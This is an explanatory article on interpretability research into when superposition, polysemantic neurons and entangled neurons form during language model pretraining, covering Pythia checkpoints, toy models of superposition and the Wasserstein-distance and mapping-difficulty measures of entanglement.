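# When superposition and entangled neurons form during language model pretraining

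## Neurons, superposition and training checkpoints

Researchers find both superposition and entangled neurons in large language models, the neural networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In superposition, a layer of the network represents more properties of the text than it has dimensions. An entangled neuron is a unit that gives very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. A network's weights start out random, so its structure has to form during training. Most of it forms in pretraining, the long phase in which an optimizer adjusts the weights on hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

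Superposition makes mechanistic interpretability harder, which is the attempt to explain what a network computes in terms of its parts. Entangled neurons make compression harder. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that removing weights from a few of these neurons harms a model's performance much more than removing weights from the same number of random neurons. What researchers can do about either problem depends partly on when it arises in training.

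### The MLP block and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) estimates that MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

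Most of the evidence on timing comes from a family of models called Pythia. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, write its MLP block, leaving out the constant terms, as

y = W_down GELU(W_up x)

Here x is the token's vector. Multiplying it by the matrix W_up gives a longer vector. GELU, a smooth function, is then applied to each entry separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turns large negative numbers into almost zero, and shrinks mildly negative numbers toward zero. Multiplying by W_down returns the result to the original length, and the model adds it to the residual stream.

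A neuron is one row of such a matrix. If the row is w, the neuron computes the dot product w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … for each token. The result, before GELU is applied, is called the pre-activation. It is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. In Pythia-1B, x has 2,048 entries and each W_up has 8,192 rows, so the 16 layers have 131,072 neurons in total.

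Papers use the word "neuron" slightly differently. Sawmya and colleagues count the rows of every MLP matrix as neurons, including those of W_down, while Kong and colleagues count only those of the matrix just before the nonlinear function. In newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose MLP block has three matrices, that matrix is called W_gate: y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)), where SiLU is another smooth function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Researchers studying what neurons mean mostly look at the activation, which is the output of the nonlinear function, and mostly at its high values, while those studying entanglement look at the whole range of the dot product, including negative values.

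### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, but the field has no agreed definition beyond that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human would understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as an interpretable property that most people would recognize, such as "this text is Python code".

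Most of this literature also assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space. If feature i is present with strength fᵢ, it adds fᵢwᵢ to the layer's state, where wᵢ is a fixed vector giving the feature's direction (not the neuron weights of the previous section). The state is the sum of these contributions. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that represents more than m features must let some directions overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up part of another, which is called interference.

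Three features in two dimensions are enough to show superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, for instance (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

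| Features present (strength 1) | State of the layer | Raw readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. When two are present, the readout recovers the right features at half strength. When all three are present, the state is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

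Storing three features in two dimensions works better the less often the features occur together. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one, and the layer can represent the third feature with very little interference. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks learned this same triangular arrangement, in which each feature has two thirds of a dimension by their measure.

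Shi and colleagues add a requirement to the definition of superposition. Feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must also be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. Without this requirement, a layer that had lost information would qualify.

### Three concepts that people run together

Superposition is a property of a layer and concerns how many features the layer represents and how their directions are arranged. Polysemanticity describes individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses this difference because, in its author's experience, researchers and grantmakers often treat the two as the same thing.

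It is hard to say exactly how common polysemantic neurons are. The same essay cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, or under 2%. The rest are not necessarily all polysemantic, since some may follow no pattern that a person could name.

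One can fairly safely infer polysemanticity from superposition, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. Suppose a layer stores two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation gives each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that one can't determine the number of features or their geometry from a list of what each neuron responds to.

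GELU acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align features with neurons rather than produce such a rotation, but this incentive is not always strong enough. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. This happens when random starting weights assign two features to one neuron and training strengthens the overlap. In other cases the mixing is part of the computation. A network can multiply x by y by subtracting (x − y)² from (x + y)² and dividing by four. A neuron that responds to x + y then looks polysemantic to anyone who expected separate neurons for x and y, although there are only two quantities to represent. The essay's author still thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity seen in practice,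 and admits to having no concrete demonstration, in a real model, of polysemanticity that arises without it.

Standard polysemanticity scores treat a neuron that fires for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river as combining two unrelated concepts, but the neuron may simply be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined this problem across nine models and 407 ambiguous words. Sentences that used the same word in different senses had more active neurons in common than sentences that shared a meaning but used different words. Among the pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. Because the inputs were chosen to contain ambiguous words, this figure does not estimate the overall error. Still, a polysemanticity score can rise because a model has learned to recognize words.

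Entanglement, as Sawmya and colleagues define it, is also a property of a neuron, but the definition doesn't involve features. A neuron is entangled if it maps similar inputs to very different outputs. For example, take the inputs A = (10, 0), B = (10, 1) and C = (0, 0), where A and B are close together and C is far from both. A neuron with weights (1, 0) outputs 10, 10 and 0, which preserves that arrangement. A neuron with weights (0, 1) outputs 0, 1 and 0, which separates A from B and merges A with C. Because a neuron computes a dot product, it can do this only if its weights point along the small difference between nearby inputs and ignore the large differences between distant ones.

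Suppose that each coordinate in this example carries one feature. The neuron with weights (0, 1) then responds to a single feature, and no feature directions overlap, so the example has entanglement without polysemanticity or superposition. A neuron can also be polysemantic without being entangled. One that fires for both French prose and Python code is polysemantic, but those inputs are very different, and the neuron need not separate similar inputs.

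Sawmya and colleagues connect entanglement with superposition by arguing that as a model packs in more features, the directions of those features have to become more similar. A neuron that handles several of them must still respond to them differently, so it has to map similar inputs to different outputs. This is a plausible argument about where entangled neurons come from, but the measures they use to find such neurons neither count features nor locate their directions. They also suspect that every neuron is polysemantic to some degree and use the word for all neurons, so polysemanticity in their sense cannot distinguish the entangled ones. Kong and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, are more careful about the link and call entanglement a "complementary case" to several features sharing a neuron.

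The training step at which entangled neurons become visible is not necessarily when superposition forms. Dating superposition requires estimating feature directions at successive points in training and showing that they come to outnumber the dimensions. A rise in polysemanticity scores could reflect superposition, chance effects of the starting weights, or a growing number of word detectors.

### Pythia and its checkpoints

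To see when superposition and entangled neurons form, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Developers seldom release many of them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a suite of models to fill this gap, with 154 checkpoints for every model. They compared it with other public suites by the model with the fewest checkpoints in each, which had 30 in GPT-Neo, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT.

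The suite, from the research group EleutherAI, has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest has 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token, and the largest has 36 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. EleutherAI trained 16 models, two of each size, one on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models that share a version were trained on the same text in the same order.

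Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A full run has 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints are the untrained model, ten early copies at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one copy every 1,000 steps. All model sizes use the same batch size, so a given step corresponds to the same number of tokens in each.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Share of the run |
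|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 25,000 | 52 billion | 17.5% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely any change can be dated. After step 1,000, a change that happens between two checkpoints has an uncertainty of about 2.1 billion tokens, and no checkpoints are available between steps 512 and 1,000. Comparisons between model sizes also need some care. Models at the same step have seen the same text, but their weights may have moved by different amounts, because the developers used a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

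Pythia is also an old suite, and its models are small compared with those that companies deploy. Kong and colleagues found entangled neurons in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, but studied only the finished versions. All their results about training come from Pythia, so the evidence that these neurons exist covers more models than the evidence about when they form.

### Pruning and the question of timing

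Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the compute needed to run it. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A good pruning method raises sparsity a lot and perplexity only a little.

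Pruning usually happens after training, when the entangled neurons are already in place. Sawmya and colleagues report that these neurons appear relatively early in training. If so, a remedy may also need to come early.

A structure can form in the first few percent of training and remain easy to change throughout the rest. Even if someone changes the first 5,000 steps, the same neurons may form again during the remaining 138,000 steps of ordinary training, particularly if predicting text well requires them. Checkpoints from an undisturbed run show when a structure appeared, but not how easily it can be changed later or whether it would come back. Testing either requires a second run in which someone changes one stretch of training and leaves the rest alone.

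Pythia's public data and training code make such experiments possible, and Biderman and colleagues ran one on a different subject, gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training, and in another version the last 21%, after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on the targeted benchmark, so a late change to the data was enough to affect behaviour. They aimed to change behaviour, and did not examine whether individual neurons had changed too.

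## What small models predict about timing

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to say at which training step the model began to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a toy model, the researcher defines the features and can track the direction of each one throughout training. Toy models are far simpler than transformers, and they cover superposition and polysemanticity rather than entanglement, but they give specific predictions to compare with a real model's checkpoints.

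### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer that is too narrow. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They call S the sparsity of the features, which has nothing to do with the share of weights that pruning removes. The network computes

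h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The hidden layer h has m entries, with m smaller than n. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. The bias b is a list of constants that the network also learns. Training minimizes the squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

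The case of two equally important features and one hidden dimension shows how much sparsity matters. Without a bias term, the network can store feature 1 and ignore feature 2, with W = [1, 0]. It then makes an error whenever feature 2 is present, and the average loss is (1 − S)/3, because the mean square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. It can also store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. It then reconstructs a feature exactly when that feature occurs alone, since ReLU sets the negative output for the other one to zero. Errors occur only when both are present, and the average loss is (1 − S)²/3. At a sparsity of 0.9, the loss is 0.033 when the network ignores a feature and 0.0033 when it uses superposition.

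Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature and found that the best arrangement of features changes abruptly. Without the ReLU, representing more features than it has dimensions never improves a network's performance, because negative interference then counts as an error too. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features of different importance and two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features when features were dense. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

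### Early or late

These results describe the arrangement at the end of training. In a short section on training dynamics, Elhage and colleagues asked whether superposition is present early or emerges only later, as the model fits in more features. They did not settle the question but reported some striking behaviour.

To follow single features, they used a score for the share of a dimension that each one has:

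Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. A feature that the network does not represent scores 0. In finished networks with many equally important features, the scores cluster at a few such fractions. During training, features jumped from one fraction to another, and some swapped places. In the run that Elhage and colleagues show, all features ended up in opposite pairs. The loss fell suddenly as features jumped, slightly the first time and more the second. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many small jumps like these.

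Another experiment had six features in three dimensions, in two groups of three whose members always occurred together. The network went through several distinct arrangements, each visible in the loss curve. The first was roughly the solution that a network without a ReLU would find, which merges correlated features into a few summary directions. The network later moved to a better solution, an octahedron in which each feature sits opposite one from the other group. This suggests that superposition develops later, but these features were strongly correlated, and a network has much less to merge when features are independent. Different runs took different paths to the octahedron, presumably depending on which arrangement they were near partway through.

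The answer also depends on what counts as superposition. Before training, W is random, so its n directions already overlap in m dimensions. Shi and colleagues also require that a decoder can recover the features, so the date of superposition depends on the decoder. They cite a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of the n features are active at once, a suitable random matrix with roughly k log(n/k) dimensions preserves enough information for an optimization procedure to recover them exactly. A wide enough toy model is therefore in superposition at step 0 if the decoder is that optimization procedure, but not if it is the model's own readout, because the untrained network can't yet reproduce its input.

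In a language model, random weights can store the identity of each token in overlapping directions in much the same way. But most features that interest researchers, such as "this text is Python code", are not in the input as separate numbers, so the network has to learn to compute them before it can store them.

### Plateaus and polygons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the jumps in more detail in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network had six features and two hidden dimensions, so W consists of six arrows in a plane. They took sparsity to its limit, where every input contains exactly one feature. This let them write an exact formula for the loss and look for its critical points, the weight settings where the gradient is zero. Training slows near these points, and the loss curve shows a plateau.

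Regular polygons are critical points. In a k-gon, k of the arrows have equal length and spacing, and the network does not represent the remaining features.

| Arrangement | Features represented | Length of each arrow | Bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 5 of 6 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 6 of 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 |

In the square, neighbouring arrows are perpendicular and opposite arrows interfere only negatively, so the network reproduces four features perfectly and all of the loss comes from the two it leaves out. In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively. A negative bias removes most of that interference, and longer arrows compensate for what the bias subtracts from the feature itself. The network then reproduces five features slightly inaccurately, which gives a lower loss than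 reproducing four perfectly and leaving out two.

Chen and colleagues then trained such networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped. The plateaus matched the losses of the polygons and their variants. In one sequence, the network went from a variant of the square to the pentagon, and then to a pentagon that also outputs the average value of the ignored feature, which lowers the loss to 0.062.

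Each time the loss dropped, the estimated complexity of the solution rose. The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient λ, which in simple cases is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights changes the loss. λ is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. The difference is 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three more numbers: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias.

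The same coefficient appears in the theory of Bayesian learning, which doesn't follow a path through the weights at all. It starts from a probability distribution over all possible weight settings and updates it on n examples. Most of the probability ends up on the arrangement with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n

plus a constant that differs between arrangements. When n is small, a simple arrangement can win despite its higher loss. As n grows, nL grows faster than λ log n, and at some point the more accurate arrangement takes over. For the change from pentagon to hexagon, the theory predicts a switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the distribution, they found it between 600 and 700.

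They propose that every jump during SGD training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supports this for most of the jumps they observed and is inconclusive for two. But a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training. They never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon has the lower loss. The figure of 600 also does not mark a point in a training run, because n is the number of examples in the dataset, not the number of training steps.

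The experiments are good evidence that a network can add features to a shared space one jump at a time. They provide little evidence about when sharing begins, because neither set of runs started from ordinary random weights. In one set, Chen and colleagues started the runs close to a square so that training would pass through plateaus with a high loss. A square has four features in two dimensions, so these runs were already in superposition at the start. The other set had 400 runs that started from samples of the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples.

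The missing hexagon suggests that intervening in training could change a network's final structure. If a network can stay at the pentagon when a better arrangement exists, the structure it ends up with depends partly on the path it took.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

The polygons don't involve individual neurons, because rotating the whole arrangement leaves the network's function unchanged. To predict when neurons become polysemantic, a toy model needs something that distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Lecomte and colleagues first described such a model in a post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, before their paper on chance polysemanticity.

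Their network has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. The output is ReLU(WWᵀx), where row Wᵢ now contains the weights of feature i on the m neurons. The network has no biases, and each training input contains a single feature at strength 1. The loss includes L1 regularization, a penalty equal to a constant κ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Leaving out constant factors, the weights of feature i change at the rate

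(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − κ sign(Wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other features. The term (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ makes each weight grow in proportion to its size until the row has a length of about 1. The sum pushes apart features that interfere positively. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

Growth and the penalty together produce a winner-take-all process. Ignoring interference, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above κ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²). Suppose κ is 0.01 and the squared length of the row is 0.9. The threshold is then 0.1, so a weight of 0.12 grows while a weight of 0.08 shrinks. Once the larger weights bring the squared length to 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.2, and a weight of 0.12 shrinks too. The smaller weights keep dropping out until one neuron represents the feature alone.

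The neuron with the largest random weight at the start is most likely to win, although the group could not prove how often it does once interference is included. The number of neurons still involved falls roughly as 1/(κt)², where t is training time, and only one is left after a time proportional to 1/κ. So the random initial weights may largely decide which neuron wins, but the result would be visible in the neurons only much later.

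Two features collide if the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both. With m neurons, the probability that any given pair collides is 1/m. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs, so about five should collide even though there are ten neurons for every feature.

About half of these collisions last. If the two starting weights have the same sign, the presence of either feature produces a false signal for the other at the output. Training then pushes both weights toward zero, and the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the ReLU at the output removes the false signal. No error remains to push the features apart, so the neuron stays polysemantic. In the example, this leaves about 2.5 polysemantic neurons.

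For n features and m neurons, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). The group's training runs, with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, followed this formula closely. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Widening a layer is therefore an inefficient way to remove polysemantic neurons, because the collisions disappear only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

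A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on the training inputs never containing two features at once. If two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1 and are both present at full strength, their contributions cancel, the neuron outputs zero, and the network misses both. Training on such inputs would push the two features onto separate neurons. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero with long training, if features occurred together often enough. The author replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the objection. Even rare co-occurrence would create some pressure to separate features. If each of two independent features is present on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000, and a language model is trained on a very large number of inputs.

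The commenter also asked why the model needs L1 regularization, since lasting collisions do no harm without it. The author answered that without the penalty one could rotate the hidden layer freely, as with the polygons. Almost every neuron would then respond to every feature, and asking which neuron represents what would mean little. The commenter accepted this explanation.

The experiment relies on L1 regularization to make neuron axes special, which limits what one can infer about language models. The post notes that this kind of regularization is not very common and is not the main reason neuron axes are special in modern networks. Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can also produce the same kind of polysemanticity. The toy neurons can also output large negative numbers, which lasting collisions depend on, while a neuron followed by GELU can't. Two features that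 share a GELU neuron would need some other way to avoid confusion, such as surrounding context that always shows which of them is present.

If polysemanticity does arise this way, a small change to training might remove it without changing the architecture. The post suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. It reports no test of this idea. A related approach is to change the initialization. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), the initial biases affected how monosemantic the trained neurons became.

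### A possible cost in training speed

Preventing superposition might also slow training down. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" on inputs with 1,024 features. Feature i occurs with probability proportional to i⁻ᵃ, so later features are rarer. The teacher multiplies each feature i by i⁻ᵇ. One student has a dimension for every feature. The others have fewer dimensions than features and compute ReLU(WᵀBWx + c), where W is a random matrix and training changes only B and c.

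The full-width student learns features one after another, starting with the most frequent. Its loss falls in proportion to t⁻ᵅ, where the exponent is

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09, and ten times as much training lowers the loss by only 19%. In the narrow students, α was close to 1 for all the values of a and b that Chen, Chen and colleagues tried, so ten times as much training cuts the loss to about a tenth. The random matrix mixes frequent and rare features in every dimension, so the student learns them all at similar rates. At t = 1,000, the full-width student had learned about 400 features and barely started on the rest, while a narrow student was learning all 1,024 in parallel.

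The advantage holds only in the middle of training, because a narrow student's loss eventually stops falling while the full-width student's keeps falling towards zero. The size of the advantage also depends on the data. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the formula already gives the full-width student an exponent of 1, so superposition doesn't improve the exponent. Language may be closer to the slow case, since Shi and colleagues report that token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1.

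Superposition alone may not explain the difference. The narrow students have a ReLU and a bias, which the full-width student lacks, and Chen, Chen and colleagues stress that the exponent of 1 appears only when both are present. A full-width student with the same output function would be a fairer comparison. The result is a reason to measure training speed in any experiment that suppresses superposition, but it doesn't prove that doing so would slow learning. It also doesn't show when superposition forms, because the random matrix imposes it from step 0 and training never changes the feature directions.

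### Phases that depend on width

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes phases that depend on network width, though they are easy to mistake for stages of training. The study trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features were represented by directions of substantial length, while others had directions of almost zero length, although all features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more features, until every feature was included. The width needed to represent them all is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active.

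The networks compared here had different widths, and each was measured after 30,000 training steps, when it had converged. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a wide network represents some features first and all of them later. Networks of every width also represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition doesn't start at the change from partial to full representation. When features had unequal frequencies, narrow networks were more likely to represent the more frequent ones. This resembles the order in which the full-width student learned its features, although that order was over training time rather than across widths. The comparison does suggest that small and large language models could end training with different arrangements of features, even if they saw the same text.

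*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) studies small transformers trained on two or three kinds of arithmetic. Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorized its training data. The paper uses "superposition" in yet another sense, with "parameter-space superposition" meaning that several learned algorithms share the same few directions of change in the weights. This develops during training, but it concerns the weights as a whole and does not show when features begin to overlap in a layer's activations.

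### Rival predictions for a large model

The toy models suggest two possible histories for a polysemantic neuron. If neurons become polysemantic because features collide by chance, the starting weights should predict which neurons do so better than guessing. A second run on the same text with different starting weights should make different neurons polysemantic. Each neuron should also change fairly steadily, and few should become or stop being polysemantic once the group has formed.

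If the network jumps between arrangements of features, the structure forms in steps as the network fits in more features. Features can change places along the way, so the starting weights should predict the final arrangement poorly, and an early checkpoint should predict it only partly. Changes should come in bursts that coincide with drops in the loss. In a large model, thousands of small jumps could add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth curve would not rule out jumps. Tracking individual neurons across checkpoints is a better test than averaging over a layer.

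The two histories can also overlap, so that chance determines which neuron gets a feature and later jumps determine how many features share the space. Neither model predicts the training step at which these changes would happen in a language model. The time in the collision model depends on the strength of a penalty that language models usually lack, and there is no known way to convert the length of a plateau in the polygon model into tokens of text.

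The two predictions also imply different times to intervene. If the starting weights decide the outcome, the best time is before training or in its first steps, possibly well before any measurement shows an unusual neuron. If the structure forms in steps, a later change could still redirect it. Both predictions are indirect for entangled neurons, because they rely on the link that Sawmya and colleagues draw between entanglement and superposition, but Pythia's checkpoints make it possible to look at the timing directly.

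## Measuring how entangled a neuron is

To follow entangled neurons through training, researchers need a score they can compute for every neuron at every checkpoint. Sawmya and colleagues introduced two. Wasserstein distance (WD) measures the shape of a neuron's outputs, and mapping difficulty (MD) compares distances between outputs with distances between inputs. MD is closer to the definition of entanglement, but most published results use WD, which needs only the outputs.

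### Wasserstein distance

WD compares the distribution of a neuron's outputs with a Gaussian (a bell curve). A neuron's dot product adds up thousands of terms (2,048 in Pythia-1B). Sums of many small, roughly independent terms tend towards a Gaussian, so a neuron with no special structure should have roughly Gaussian outputs. Sawmya and colleagues found this for most neurons in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but a small group in every MLP block had output distributions with very different, irregular shapes.

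The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose one matrix in one MLP block, such as W_up in the second block.
2. Run text through the model and record the vector x that enters the matrix at each token. Kong and colleagues use the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
3. For each neuron, compute the output y = w · x at every token.
4. Subtract the mean of these outputs and divide by their standard deviation, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1.
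5. Compute the 1-Wasserstein distance between the normalized outputs and a standard Gaussian.

The formula for the last step is

WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's normalized outputs fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the Gaussian. In practice, one sorts the outputs, pairs each with the Gaussian value of the same rank, and averages the gaps. WD is the average distance the outputs would have to move to become Gaussian.

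Suppose that half of a neuron's outputs are −1 and half are +1. They already have mean 0 and variance 1. The outputs at +1 are paired with the upper half of the Gaussian, from 0 upwards. A Gaussian value of 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.9, a value of 1 leaves no gap, and a value of 2 leaves a gap of 1. The average gap across both halves is about 0.535.

Normalization matters because neurons differ widely in the size of their outputs. A neuron with perfectly Gaussian outputs and a standard deviation of 10 scores 0 with normalization, but would score about 7.2 without it, far more than the neuron with only two outputs. Multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive constant or adding a bias also leaves its WD unchanged.

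Sawmya and colleagues show two neurons from Llama-2-7B, one picked at random and one highly entangled. Some simple distributions help to put their scores in context:

| Outputs | WD |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 |
| Random neuron in Llama-2-7B | 0.050 |
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 0.15 |
| Entangled neuron in Llama-2-7B | 0.524 |
| Two values, each on 50% of tokens | 0.535 |
| Two values, one of them on 10% of tokens | 0.76 |

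The entangled neuron's output distribution is about as far from a Gaussian as that of a neuron with only two possible outputs. Distributions with many different shapes can have the same Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian, so the entangled neuron's outputs may not have two peaks.

"Wasserstein neurons" are the neurons with the highest WD in their layer. The cutoff is a percentile rather than a fixed score, and it varies between experiments from the top 1% to the top 10%. Every layer therefore has Wasserstein neurons, even in an untrained model where all outputs are close to Gaussian, so the scores matter as well as the ranking.

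In Llama-2-7B, neurons with high WD appear in every W_up and W_gate matrix but only in some W_down matrices. Looking for large weights doesn't find these neurons. In the second W_up matrix of Pythia-1.4B, only one of the top 3% of neurons by WD was also in the top 3% by average weight size. Each group has about 246 neurons, so chance alone would give an overlap of about seven.

### Mapping difficulty

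MD looks at pairs of inputs. For inputs xᵢ and xⱼ with outputs yᵢ and yⱼ, it is

MD = mean over pairs of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| / N_y) / (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / N_x)

N_x is the largest distance between any two inputs in the sample, and N_y is the median distance between two outputs of the neuron. If two inputs are 0.2 of the maximum distance apart and their outputs are 3 times the median distance apart, the pair contributes 3/0.2 = 15. A pair at the maximum input distance and the median output distance contributes 1.

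For the inputs A = (10, 0), B = (10, 1) and C = (0, 0) from the earlier example, the largest input distance is 10.05, between B and C. The neuron with weights (1, 0) has outputs 10, 10 and 0, so its median output distance is 10. The neuron with weights (0, 1) has outputs 0, 1 and 0, so its median output distance is 1.

| Pair | Input distance / N_x | Contribution, weights (1, 0) | Contribution, weights (0, 1) |
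|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0 | 10.05 |
| A and C | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **MD (average)** | | **0.67** | **3.68** |

Almost all of the second neuron's score comes from A and B, the two similar inputs that it separates. But both neurons have the same WD, because their outputs (10, 10, 0 and 0, 1, 0) are mirror images after normalization and a Gaussian is symmetric. Whether WD is a good substitute for MD in a language model therefore has to be tested empirically.

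N_y is the median rather than the maximum or the mean. Sawmya and colleagues first considered the maximum, but a few extreme pairs determine it. An entangled neuron has many pairs with unusually large output differences, which raise the mean, so dividing by the mean would partly hide the pairs that MD is supposed to detect.

N_x is simpler because all neurons in a layer receive the same inputs. One extreme input can change N_x, and therefore every score in the layer, but it doesn't change the neurons' ranking. Comparing MD values between layers or checkpoints is riskier because N_x may differ.

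The original definition uses all pairs of inputs, which quickly requires a lot of computation because 2,000 tokens already give almost two million pairs. Kong and colleagues sample pairs at random instead.

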